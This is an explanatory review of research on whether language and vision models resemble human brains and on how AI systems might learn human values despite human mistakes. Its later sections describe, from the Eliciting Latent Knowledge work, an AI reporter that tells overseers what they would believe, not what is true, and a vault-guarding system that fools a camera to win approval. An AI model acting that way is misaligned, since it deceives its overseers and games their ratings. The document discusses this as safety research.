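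FastText, a static word model, predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT's last layer. Context did add some information. In English, BERT's last layer explained variance that its static word representations did not in 46 of 416 regions, while the static representations explained no extra variance in any region. Hadidi and colleagues, by contrast, found that static models did worse than every model that uses context. The results may differ because *The Little Prince* is a simple story and BERT was given only one sentence at a time, so context had little chance to help.

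In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) asked how much learning a language contributes to a brain score. Parra trained 25 copies of the smallest GPT-2, five on simple English stories and 20 on various kinds of computer code. The table compares the average correlations for the trained copies and three untrained ones, without dividing by a noise ceiling.

| Recordings | Untrained | Trained on code | Trained on English |
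|---|---|---|---|
| Passages (243 sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Sentences, with electrodes | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Training on English gave clearly better scores than training on code for the passages and the 1,000 sentences, but made no clear difference for the other recordings. An untrained network still reached about half of the English-trained score on the passages and more than four-fifths of it on the 1,000 sentences, so Parra recommends reporting how far a model exceeds an otherwise identical untrained one. In representational similarity analysis, English-trained models also did better on the passages, with a correlation of up to 0.14, compared with 0.07 or less for code. But on two other sets of recordings, the models trained on machine code were the most similar to brain activity.

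The earlier *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) found a sharper contrast. Brain alignment disappeared in models trained on protein data instead of text, and in text-trained models it survived when Parra compressed the brain data to 50 dimensions. It seems odd that the protein models did worse than untrained ones, but their vocabulary was not designed for English, so perhaps they could hardly tell one English sentence from another. Parra's 2026 study is a fairer test because all its models used the same vocabulary.

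Parra also trained some of the 2026 models on English stories with the word order shuffled. This didn't detectably lower their scores on the passages, although there were only three models per condition. If a network can get a similar brain score without ever learning from normal word order, a high score is little evidence that a model represents who did what to whom. This is a serious limitation of using brain scores to study moral concepts, because "the nurse hurt the patient" and "the patient hurt the nurse" contain the same words, and only their order shows who was harmed.

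### Stricter tests

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) argues that a model should pass four tests before anyone calls it aligned with the brain. It must predict brain recordings better than both simple features and the best of several controls, such as random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time. Its relationships with different parts of the brain must follow the same pattern as another brain's. Removing one kind of information from the model must specifically harm the predictions that should depend on it. And its results must come close enough to the limit set by the recordings' reliability.

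Jia applied these tests to three sets of recordings, and no model passed any of them. Many results would have counted as successes under looser rules. For example, 1,224 of the 2,304 comparisons of patterns across the brain were positive until Jia compared them with controls.

Jia checked that the four tests could be passed by running them on artificial data with a known signal, which passed them all. Jia also used one brain recording in place of a model and tried to match it to another recording. It passed the pattern test in one set of recordings but failed in another, where the two recordings came from different people. Since a human brain recording can fail the pattern test, a model's failure on it shouldn't count heavily against the model.

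There are other reasons to think the tests were too strict or too insensitive. Only 35 of the 414 prediction results had a positive correlation, whereas models in most other studies predict brain activity at least slightly. The best of several noisy controls will also tend to score well by luck. One of the controls that most often scored highest mixed up the labels of the model's layers. If all layers predict the brain about equally well, as Yang and colleagues found, that control may keep much of the information it was supposed to remove. Jia doesn't claim that language models can never align with brains, and the results wouldn't support that.

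Comparing patterns across regions has worked better in vision. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. Several very different models got nearly the same scores on the usual measures. With regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

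Höfling and colleagues then looked at how well activity in one region of a person's brain matched activity in each region of another person's. Each region, including V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, has a characteristic profile of strong and weak matches. These profiles were very similar from person to person. No model reproduced the profiles as well as people's brains did, and the V-JEPA 2 models, which had the highest ordinary scores, were often among the worst. A model that predicts V1 and much later areas equally well is a poor model of V1, though it may be useful for predicting brain activity.

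The study also shows that a model can reach the "human level" under one noise ceiling and fall well short under another. Predicting one person's brain recordings from another's gives a low ceiling because both recordings are noisy. Averaging everyone else's recordings first removes much of the noise, which makes the ceiling substantially higher.

### Lowering brain alignment on purpose

All these studies only measure resemblance. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, made models less like the brain and tested what else they lost. They continued training BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on stories that people had read in a scanner. The goal was to keep the models good at predicting words while making their activity useless for predicting the scans. The researchers attached a component that predicted the scans from a model's activity,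 and adjusted the model to make those predictions worse.

Comparison models went through the same procedure but with the scans in scrambled order, so their training contained no real link between text and brain activity. Merlin and Toneva then tested all the models on more than 200 language datasets, on topics such as grammar, meaning and reasoning.

Overall, models that had lost their brain alignment did worse than the comparison models. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with one set of scans (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the other, where the procedure had less effect on brain alignment. No single area of language showed a significant loss when Merlin and Toneva averaged across models and scans. Models trained to predict the scans better had stronger language ability than the comparison models, although the original models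 were still better in some cases.

This is the best evidence that brain scores reflect something models need for language. But scrambled scans are an imperfect comparison because they contain nothing systematic for the procedure to remove, so the comparison models may simply have changed less. Removing another equally predictable property, such as word length, would be a fairer test. The result also wouldn't establish that models process language as brains do, because any system that follows a story, however it works, will do worse without information about what the words mean.

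### Do brain scores and shared errors go together?

*How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) found low and sometimes negative correlations between how well vision models match brain recordings and how well they match behaviour. If brain scores and shared errors both measured how human-like a model's processing is, models that did well on one should do well on the other. The study mainly used Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares models with brain recordings from primates and with behaviour, including error consistency. Across 80 models and 69 measures of all kinds, the average correlation between two measures was 0.198. The two models with the best overall scores ranked 71st and 75th on the neural measures.

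Noise may explain part of this, because unreliable measures correlate less than the things they are meant to measure:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. For a true correlation of 0.9 to appear as 0.198, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.22, and measures that noisy would be nearly useless for ranking models.

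Predicting people's odd-one-out choices is the measure closest to concepts. Models' scores on it correlated more with their scores for V1 than with their scores for later visual areas or on the other behavioural measures. This is surprising because V1 responds to simple features such as edges, while the later areas do more to distinguish one kind of object from another.

In language, Schrimpf and colleagues found that models with higher brain scores also predicted people's reading times better. But those brain scores came from randomly divided text, and Hadidi and colleagues recommend rechecking other correlations found with that method. The finding is also about reading times rather than mistakes. A more direct test would record people's brain activity as they read sentences like "the key to the cabinets were rusty", where the verb wrongly agrees with the nearer noun. If this error, called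 attraction, has the same cause in models and people, models that show it should predict brain activity better than models that don't, especially when readers overlook the mistake.

### Training on scans of moral judgments

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, tried to make models more like the brain on moral questions. They used brain scans from an earlier experiment in which people read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each on a four-point scale. They fine-tuned three related models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on the scans, on everyday moral judgments from the ETHICS benchmark, or on both. The table shows how well the models' activity then predicted scans held back from training, measured as an average correlation without a noise ceiling.

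| Fine-tuning | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.217 | 0.173 | 0.271 |
| Judgments only | Not reported | 0.145 | 0.266 |
| Judgments and scans together | 0.213 | 0.156 | 0.273 |
| Judgments, then scans | Not reported | 0.144 | 0.264 |
| Scans, then judgments | Not reported | Not reported | 0.237 |

No kind of fine-tuning significantly raised the brain score, and most lowered it slightly. The models did learn to make moral judgments, with RoBERTa averaging 79% on the ordinary ETHICS test after training on judgments alone and reaching 92% in its best run. Adding brain scans to the training didn't improve accuracy. So a model can learn to match people's moral judgments without its activity becoming measurably more like human brain activity.

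However, the measure may have been too crude to detect a change. Karpov and colleagues included visual regions as a control, and their models predicted the regions associated with moral reasoning no better than the visual ones. People read the scenarios on a screen, so the visual regions would have responded to the text as it appeared, and a regression might predict that response from the text's length or timing. If most of the brain score comes from such features, the way a model represents harm could change considerably without much effect on its score.

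The models were also small, with at most 864 million parameters, and Karpov and colleagues call for more scans of moral reasoning. The shortage of scans may matter more than the size of the models, since Merlin and Toneva improved the language ability of models of roughly similar size by training them on scans, with either 1,211 or 4,028 brain images available from each person.

A higher brain score would not have settled the matter either. Training on scans rewards a model for predicting scans, just as Centaur's training rewarded it for predicting choices, so a higher score could be another form of copying. It would be more informative if training on scans helped a model predict people's judgments of new scenarios, particularly edited ones like the one about the rightfully convicted prisoner.

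## Value learning: what shared concepts and copied mistakes contribute

Predicting people's judgments is only part of value learning. People's judgments and choices contain mistakes, so an AI system also has to work out what people were trying to do. Human-like concepts should make that easier, but making the same mistakes as people may not, because a system can reproduce a mistake without recognising it as one.

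### Seeing the situation as the person does

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard way to infer what someone wants from what they do. A learner watches a person act and looks for the reward function that best explains the actions. This function is a numerical description of how much the person values each outcome. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that this method fails if the learner ignores how the person represents the situation. For example, someone may stand in a bike lane because they haven't noticed it. A learner that assumes they have noticed it may conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

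The usual method applies Bayes' rule to a path ζ and a possible reward function R:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

To calculate P(ζ | R), the learner assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of where each action leads. Rane and colleagues replace this with the person's construal, T̃, a simplified and possibly mistaken picture, and infer the two together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

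In their example, Alice is looking for coffee in a city with a bakery and a fast-food restaurant. Suppose a learner watches her make three trips. On the first two, the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. On the third, the bakery is on the open street, and she goes there. Suppose also that she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and always picks the restaurant when she thinks she can't reach the bakery. (The numbers are invented.)

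| Alice prefers | Knows the building is unlocked | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.950 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.050 |

If all four combinations start out equally likely, a learner that considers all of them ends up 91% sure that Alice prefers the bakery. A learner that assumes she knows about the building compares only the two "yes" rows and ends up 95% sure that she prefers fast food.

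A third learner might share Alice's mistaken belief that the building is locked. It would compare only the "no" rows and be 95% sure that she prefers the bakery, which is right. So a shared mistake can help a learner infer someone's preferences. But this learner couldn't tell Alice about the way into the courtyard, which would be the most useful thing to do for her.

Rane and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring the construal:

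γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before, and D measures how far the person's picture differs from the truth. If γ is 0.9, R_max is 1 and the person is completely wrong about where one action leads (D = 2), the limit on the loss is 180. But total reward in this setting can only lie between −10 and 10, so no loss can exceed 20. For a mistake like Alice's, the formula therefore neither rules out the worst possible loss nor predicts how large the loss will be.

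They therefore ran simulations in small mazes, where some travellers didn't realise they could walk through light-coloured gaps in the walls. When such a traveller could reach their preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the standard learner was confidently wrong about what they wanted, while the learner that also inferred the construal was right.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% of them correctly inferred which goal the traveller preferred, and in the hard one, 70% did. Across scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the learner that inferred construals and at 0.76 with those of the standard one, though four points are too few for either figure to mean much. The instructions warned participants that the gaps were hard to see and that some travellers might miss them. The experiment therefore shows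 that people can allow for someone else's view of a situation when given a hint, but it doesn't show that they do so without one.

### Similar representations and safer learning

Alice was missing a single fact, but a learner may also differ from people in which actions it considers alike. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) imagine a household robot that steals some sweets and is mildly scolded. Its owner would want it to avoid every action that people consider similar, without having to try each one first.

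Their theory describes how a learner predicts the rating of a new action from the ratings of familiar ones. In the simplest case there are two familiar actions, and the new one is equally similar to both:

prediction = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (v + s)

The known ratings are y₁ and y₂, c is the similarity between the new action and each familiar one, s is the similarity between the two familiar ones, and v is a constant. Suppose people rate stealing sweets at −30 and stealing a shirt at −40, where 0 is neutral, and the new action is taking a colleague's lunch. If c is 0.6, s is 0.4 and v is 1, the prediction is −30. A learner that underestimates c by 0.4 predicts −10, while one that overestimates s by the same amount predicts about −23. Knowing how new actions relate to familiar ones matters more than knowing how the familiar ones relate to each other.

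In more than 2,300 simulated runs, learners did worse as Wynn and colleagues scrambled more of their similarity information. Beyond a certain point, the learners did worse than one that ignored similarity. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the simulation calculated the correct similarities from the moral scores the learners were trying to predict.

A second experiment used real human judgments. People rated 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, on ten scales from 0 to 100. They also judged how similar the actions were. Four GPT models and sixteen models that turn text into lists of numbers also supplied similarity scores. A simple learning agent then used one model's scores to choose among ten actions at a time, and received roughly the average human rating of its choice as a reward. It learned from 25 of the actions over 1,000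 turns, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

The table shows how the human-likeness of a model's similarities correlated with the average rating of the agent's choices among new actions and with the number of bad actions (rated below 50) that the agent took while learning.

| Value | Average rating, new actions | Bad actions while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.14 |
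| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Social status | 0.55 | −0.19 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Agents with more human-like similarities made better choices among new actions on nine of the ten scales. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty was the exception because it depends so much on who attempts the task.

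The evidence on safety is weaker. While learning, agents with more human-like similarities earned higher average ratings on all ten scales, but on four of them, including morality and compassion, they also took slightly more bad actions. The significance levels are also hard to trust, because Wynn and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for correlations as small as 0.13. That is impossible with 20 models, so they must have counted repeated runs of the same model as separate observations.

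They also had nine large language models choose actions directly. The models took almost no bad actions, and the correlation between how human-like their similarities were and the ratings they earned was only 0.10. Most had already been trained extensively on human preferences, so they had little left to learn. These results fit Wynn and colleagues' description of human-like representations as helpful "although not sufficient".

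In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) examined what makes a model group things as people do. They had 77 open models judge the similarity of 128 everyday objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. Models post-trained to follow instructions were among the closest to people, while the number of parameters made little difference. With omission bias, by contrast, chat training seems to have made a model less like people. But the similarity study relied on asking models questions, so a base model may group objects as people do and still score poorly because it is bad at answering questions.

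### Why behaviour doesn't separate values from mistakes

Wynn's agents were rewarded for matching human ratings, so the ratings were correct by definition. If the raters had all shared a bias, the agents would have learned it as a value. To avoid this, a value learner has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, but behaviour alone doesn't determine which parts of it reflect wants and which reflect mistakes.

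Suppose Dana gets a bonus every year and can either save it or spend it. She spends it 88% of the time. A common model of noisy choice gives

P(spend) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (value of spending − value of saving)))

where b is how reliably she picks the option she values more. At least three accounts of Dana fit her behaviour equally well:

| Account of Dana | Value of saving | Value of spending | How she chooses | P(spend) |
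|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to save, chooses badly | 1 | 0 | Adds 3 to whatever is immediate; b = 1 | 88% |
| Wants to save, chooses badly | 2 | 0 | Tends to pick what she values less; b = −1 | 88% |
| Wants to spend, chooses well | 0 | 2 | Tends to pick what she values more; b = 1 | 88% |

An AI system would help Dana spend her money if it accepted the third account, and save it if it accepted either of the others.

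More observations can't fully settle which account is right. Suppose Dana also has to decide now what to do with next year's bonus, so that neither option is immediate. The first account predicts that she will choose to spend it only 27% of the time, and the third still predicts 88%. If she mostly chooses to save, the third account is wrong as it stands, but we can easily repair it by supposing that she truly values spending now and saving later. The second account is even harder to rule out. It reverses both what she wants and how she chooses, so it always makes the same predictions as the third.

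Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this in general. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, they take the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. So even a learner that knew what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't deduce what the person valued. Whatever the learner then did on the person's behalf, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with everything it had seen.

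When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether the right explanation would be the simplest, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They found that some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person wants nothing and just acts this way, or that the person's only wish is to do exactly what they do.

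They also argue that any sensible explanation is more complicated than these, since it has to specify every human bias in detail. This is not a very secure conjecture, because a detailed explanation can still be the shortest available if the behaviour comes from the process it describes. But their other argument doesn't depend on it. A program that picks the highest-scoring option is about as long as one that picks the lowest, and a list of values is about as long as the same list with every sign reversed. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who pursues their values from one who pursues the opposite and always fails.

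Yet people make this distinction all the time. When a friend misses a train, hardly anyone concludes that the friend wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. These assumptions vary somewhat, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions differently.

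Shared concepts could be especially valuable here. Language models learn from text in which people give in to temptation, regret it and apologise, so they may acquire much the same assumptions. But a shared mistake is poor evidence that a model has acquired them. All three accounts of Dana predict that she will spend the money, so a model could make that prediction using any of them.

### Building in the biases, or learning them

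One practical response is to tell the learner which mistakes to expect. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever is close. In their model, the appeal of something d steps away is its value divided by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias.

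This can make people change their minds on the way to a goal. Suppose k is 1 and a hungry walker assigns a value of 10 to a meal at a vegetarian café and 6 to a doughnut. At the start, the café is five steps away and the doughnut shop is three, so the café's appeal is about 1.7 (10/6) and the doughnut's is 1.5 (6/4). The walker sets off for the café. Outside the doughnut shop, with the café still two steps away, the café's appeal has risen to about 3.3 (10/3), but the doughnut's has risen to 6, so the walker goes in for a doughnut.

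A learner that models this bias can infer preferences from the route as well as the destination. Evans and colleagues gave such a learner three walks, two of which ended at a doughnut shop and one at the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the café. A learner that didn't model the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. When 120 people judged similar walks, they too gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it, although they had seen the walker choose the café twice.

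This approach depends on the learner expecting the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that expects hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

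Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead. Given Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they needed some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational. They tested the idea on 12 simulated people, half of them with random noise in their choices, who moved around a grid collecting rewards. The table shows how much of the available reward a system could collect by pursuing the goals it had inferred.

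| What the learner assumes | Average of all 12 | Rational person | Rational but noisy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person is rational | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Person is rational but noisy | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Some goals are known; learns the biases | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Person is close to rational; learns the biases | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Neither; learns the biases anyway | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Person is rational (exact planner) | 72% | 98% | 9% |

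The fifth row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without a starting assumption about rationality or goals, the learner collected almost nothing.

All the learners except the last used a neural network that could only approximate planning. For a perfectly rational person, replacing it with an exact calculation raised the result to 98%, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases. In their results, the exact planner did better for people who reliably followed their plans, including biased people, but far worse for several of the noisy people. On average, it did worse than either successful method of learning. Since real people are both biased and noisy, learning looks more promising than the study's conclusion suggests. However, each simulated person had one simple bias, and the learner saw 8,000 examples of their behaviour.

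Even a rough estimate of how reliable people are affects what a learner infers from their choices. Suppose someone picks A over B once, and the learner knows only that one option is worth 1 more to that person than the other. If the learner assumes that b is 5, it will be 99% sure that the person prefers A, but if it assumes that b is 1, it will be only 73% sure. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) found that overestimating people's rationality can make a learner's inferences much worse, and that fitting b to real data helps even when people also have systematic biases.

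Imperfect decisions can also reveal more about a person's preferences than rational ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both, so a learner can't tell which one they prefer, but an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one they want more.

Uncertainty has a similar effect in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which analyses how people trade one kind of mistake against another. For example, a doctor who treats patients once the chance of disease reaches 20% is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Decisions about patients with a 1% or a 99% chance reveal much less, since nearly every doctor would make the same ones. The study proves that a learner can identify such a trade-off even if the decision-maker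 isn't perfect, but the learner still has to assume that the decision-maker is trying to avoid mistakes.

### When a model matches every human answer

A model that predicted every human answer, right or wrong, might have learned what people are trying to judge and how they misjudge it, or it might have learned only what they will say.

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about meaning in 1982. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. What makes it true that by "plus" she means addition rather than another rule that fits all her past answers? Kripke's example of such a rule was "quus", which *Meaning and Rule-Following* defines as giving the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. An obvious reply is that she would say 125, not 5, if someone asked her for 68 plus 57. On this view, what she means depends on how she is disposed to answer.

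One of Kripke's objections was that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose the woman regularly forgets to carry and so would answer 115. If her dispositions settle what she means, then 115 is the correct answer to the question as she understands it, and she hasn't made a mistake. To call her answer a mistake, we need a standard other than what she would say.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* lists the appeal to dispositions as one of the two most discussed direct answers to Kripke. Defenders of this answer can reply that only some dispositions count, such as those a person has when rested and attentive. Critics answer that rested people make mistakes too, and that it is hard to identify the right conditions without already knowing what the person means.

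A model trained to predict people's answers, as Centaur was, is a model of their dispositions. That is good enough for most questions. But if people approve of a plan because they have overlooked one of its victims, the model will predict their approval without indicating that they would object if they noticed the victim.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same ambiguity in an AI system that guards a diamond. The system has a predictor, which predicts what will happen in the vault and what the camera will show, and a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter is trained on answers that people gave after watching videos of the vault.

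There are two ways to be good at this. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In simple cases, both give the same answers. But if a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera lens, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

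Training will tend to select the simulator when the training data contains mistakes. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 20 wrong. A perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 980. A reporter that reproduces all 20 mistakes is therefore probably not a direct translator.

This complicates the argument from shared mistakes. To imitate people so closely, the simulator presumably has to represent how they think about diamonds, cameras and thieves, so the mistakes would be good evidence that it has modelled human concepts. But they would also be evidence that it uses those concepts to predict what people will believe rather than to tell them what is true.

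Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistaken labels aside, because the problem remains without them. If every label is correct, the two kinds of reporter do equally well in training, and it isn't obvious which one training will produce. It also isn't easy to design training that favours the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could get around this by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary more without being more truthful.

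### Recognising a mistake as well as predicting it

If a model predicted people's mistake and also recognised it as a mistake, that would be a better sign that it understands what they are trying to judge. For example, in the story where Ali turns on the stove while the stew stays on the table, suppose we are told that the stew is hot and the stove is across the room, so the right answer is clear, but many people still get it wrong. A researcher could ask a model what happens to the stew and what most people will say.

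| Model | What happens to the stew? | What will most people say? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the same shortcut as people | It gets warmer | It gets warmer |
| Understands heat but not people | It gets colder | It gets colder |
| Predicts the mistake and recognises it | It gets colder | It gets warmer |

If the researcher compared only the models' answers to the first question, the first model would look the most human and the other two would look identical. But a value learner should resemble the third model, because only that model could warn someone that they were about to misjudge the stew.

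Evans and colleagues' learner does this on a very small scale. It can predict that the walker will end up in the doughnut shop and treat that as a lapse. Large language models have shown parts of this ability. For example, GPT-5 predicted fairly well which moral scenarios people would find confusing, but this is easier than predicting what people will get wrong.

A proper test would also have to include popular answers that are right. Otherwise a model could succeed by calling every popular answer a mistake. Suppose the popular answer is wrong on 30 of 100 questions. A model that labels all 100 popular answers as mistakes will catch all 30 real ones, but it will also mislabel 70 correct answers. A model that catches 27 mistakes and mislabels 7 correct answers is much more useful.

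For moral questions, the researcher could use dilemmas that people judge differently depending on which of two wordings they read. The model should predict both judgments and point out that they conflict. The researcher could then show people both wordings, ask which judgment they want to keep, and check whether the model had predicted their choice.

A human simulator could pass even this test by predicting what people say after they have thought about it. That would be better than predicting their first reaction, and good enough for many purposes. The simulator would be wrong only where careful people are still wrong, for instance because they lack a fact that the model has.

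Human-like mistakes have one practical advantage, which is that people can anticipate them and prepare for them. In their later paper on concept alignment, Rane and colleagues hope for AI systems that make fewer "weird" mistakes, such as a self-driving car making an error that no human driver would.

But shared mistakes also make a system harder to supervise. Suppose an AI system and the person checking its work each overlook 10% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous plans get past both. If they overlook the same plans, 10% get past both, and the person catches nothing the system missed. It would therefore be better for a supervised system to understand human mistakes without making them itself.

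### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A model could pass all these tests and still not use the information it has learned when choosing actions. In the vault, the system chooses whichever plan it expects people to rate most highly after seeing the video. Suppose locking the door has a 95% chance of keeping the diamond safe and a 95% chance of satisfying the people who watch. Taping a photograph over the camera lens has only a 10% chance of keeping the diamond safe, but a 99% chance of satisfying them. The system chooses the photograph because it compares plans only by their expected ratings, even though its predictor represents that the photograph doesn't protect the diamond.

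Wynn and colleagues' study gives a small example of the same gap. Representations affected how well the agents learned, but the researchers decided what the agents would pursue. As a control, the researchers rewarded agents for the number of characters in each action's description, which had nothing to do with values. An agent with human similarity judgments learned to pursue this too, and earned an average reward of 70, compared with 80 for an agent that judged similarity by length. The human-like representation made the goal somewhat harder to learn, but didn't give the agent a different one. When the reward was for morality instead, the agent with human similarity judgments took only about 38 bad actions in 1,000 turns, compared with 594 for the agent that judged similarity by length.

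Knowledge of people's mistakes is particularly open to misuse. Suppose a walker prefers the café to the doughnut shop but can't resist doughnuts up close. One navigation app recommends a slightly longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. Another earns a commission from the shop and recommends the route past its window. Both apps could correctly predict what the walker will do on each route and which choice the walker will regret. Someone would have to look at the routes they recommend to tell them apart.
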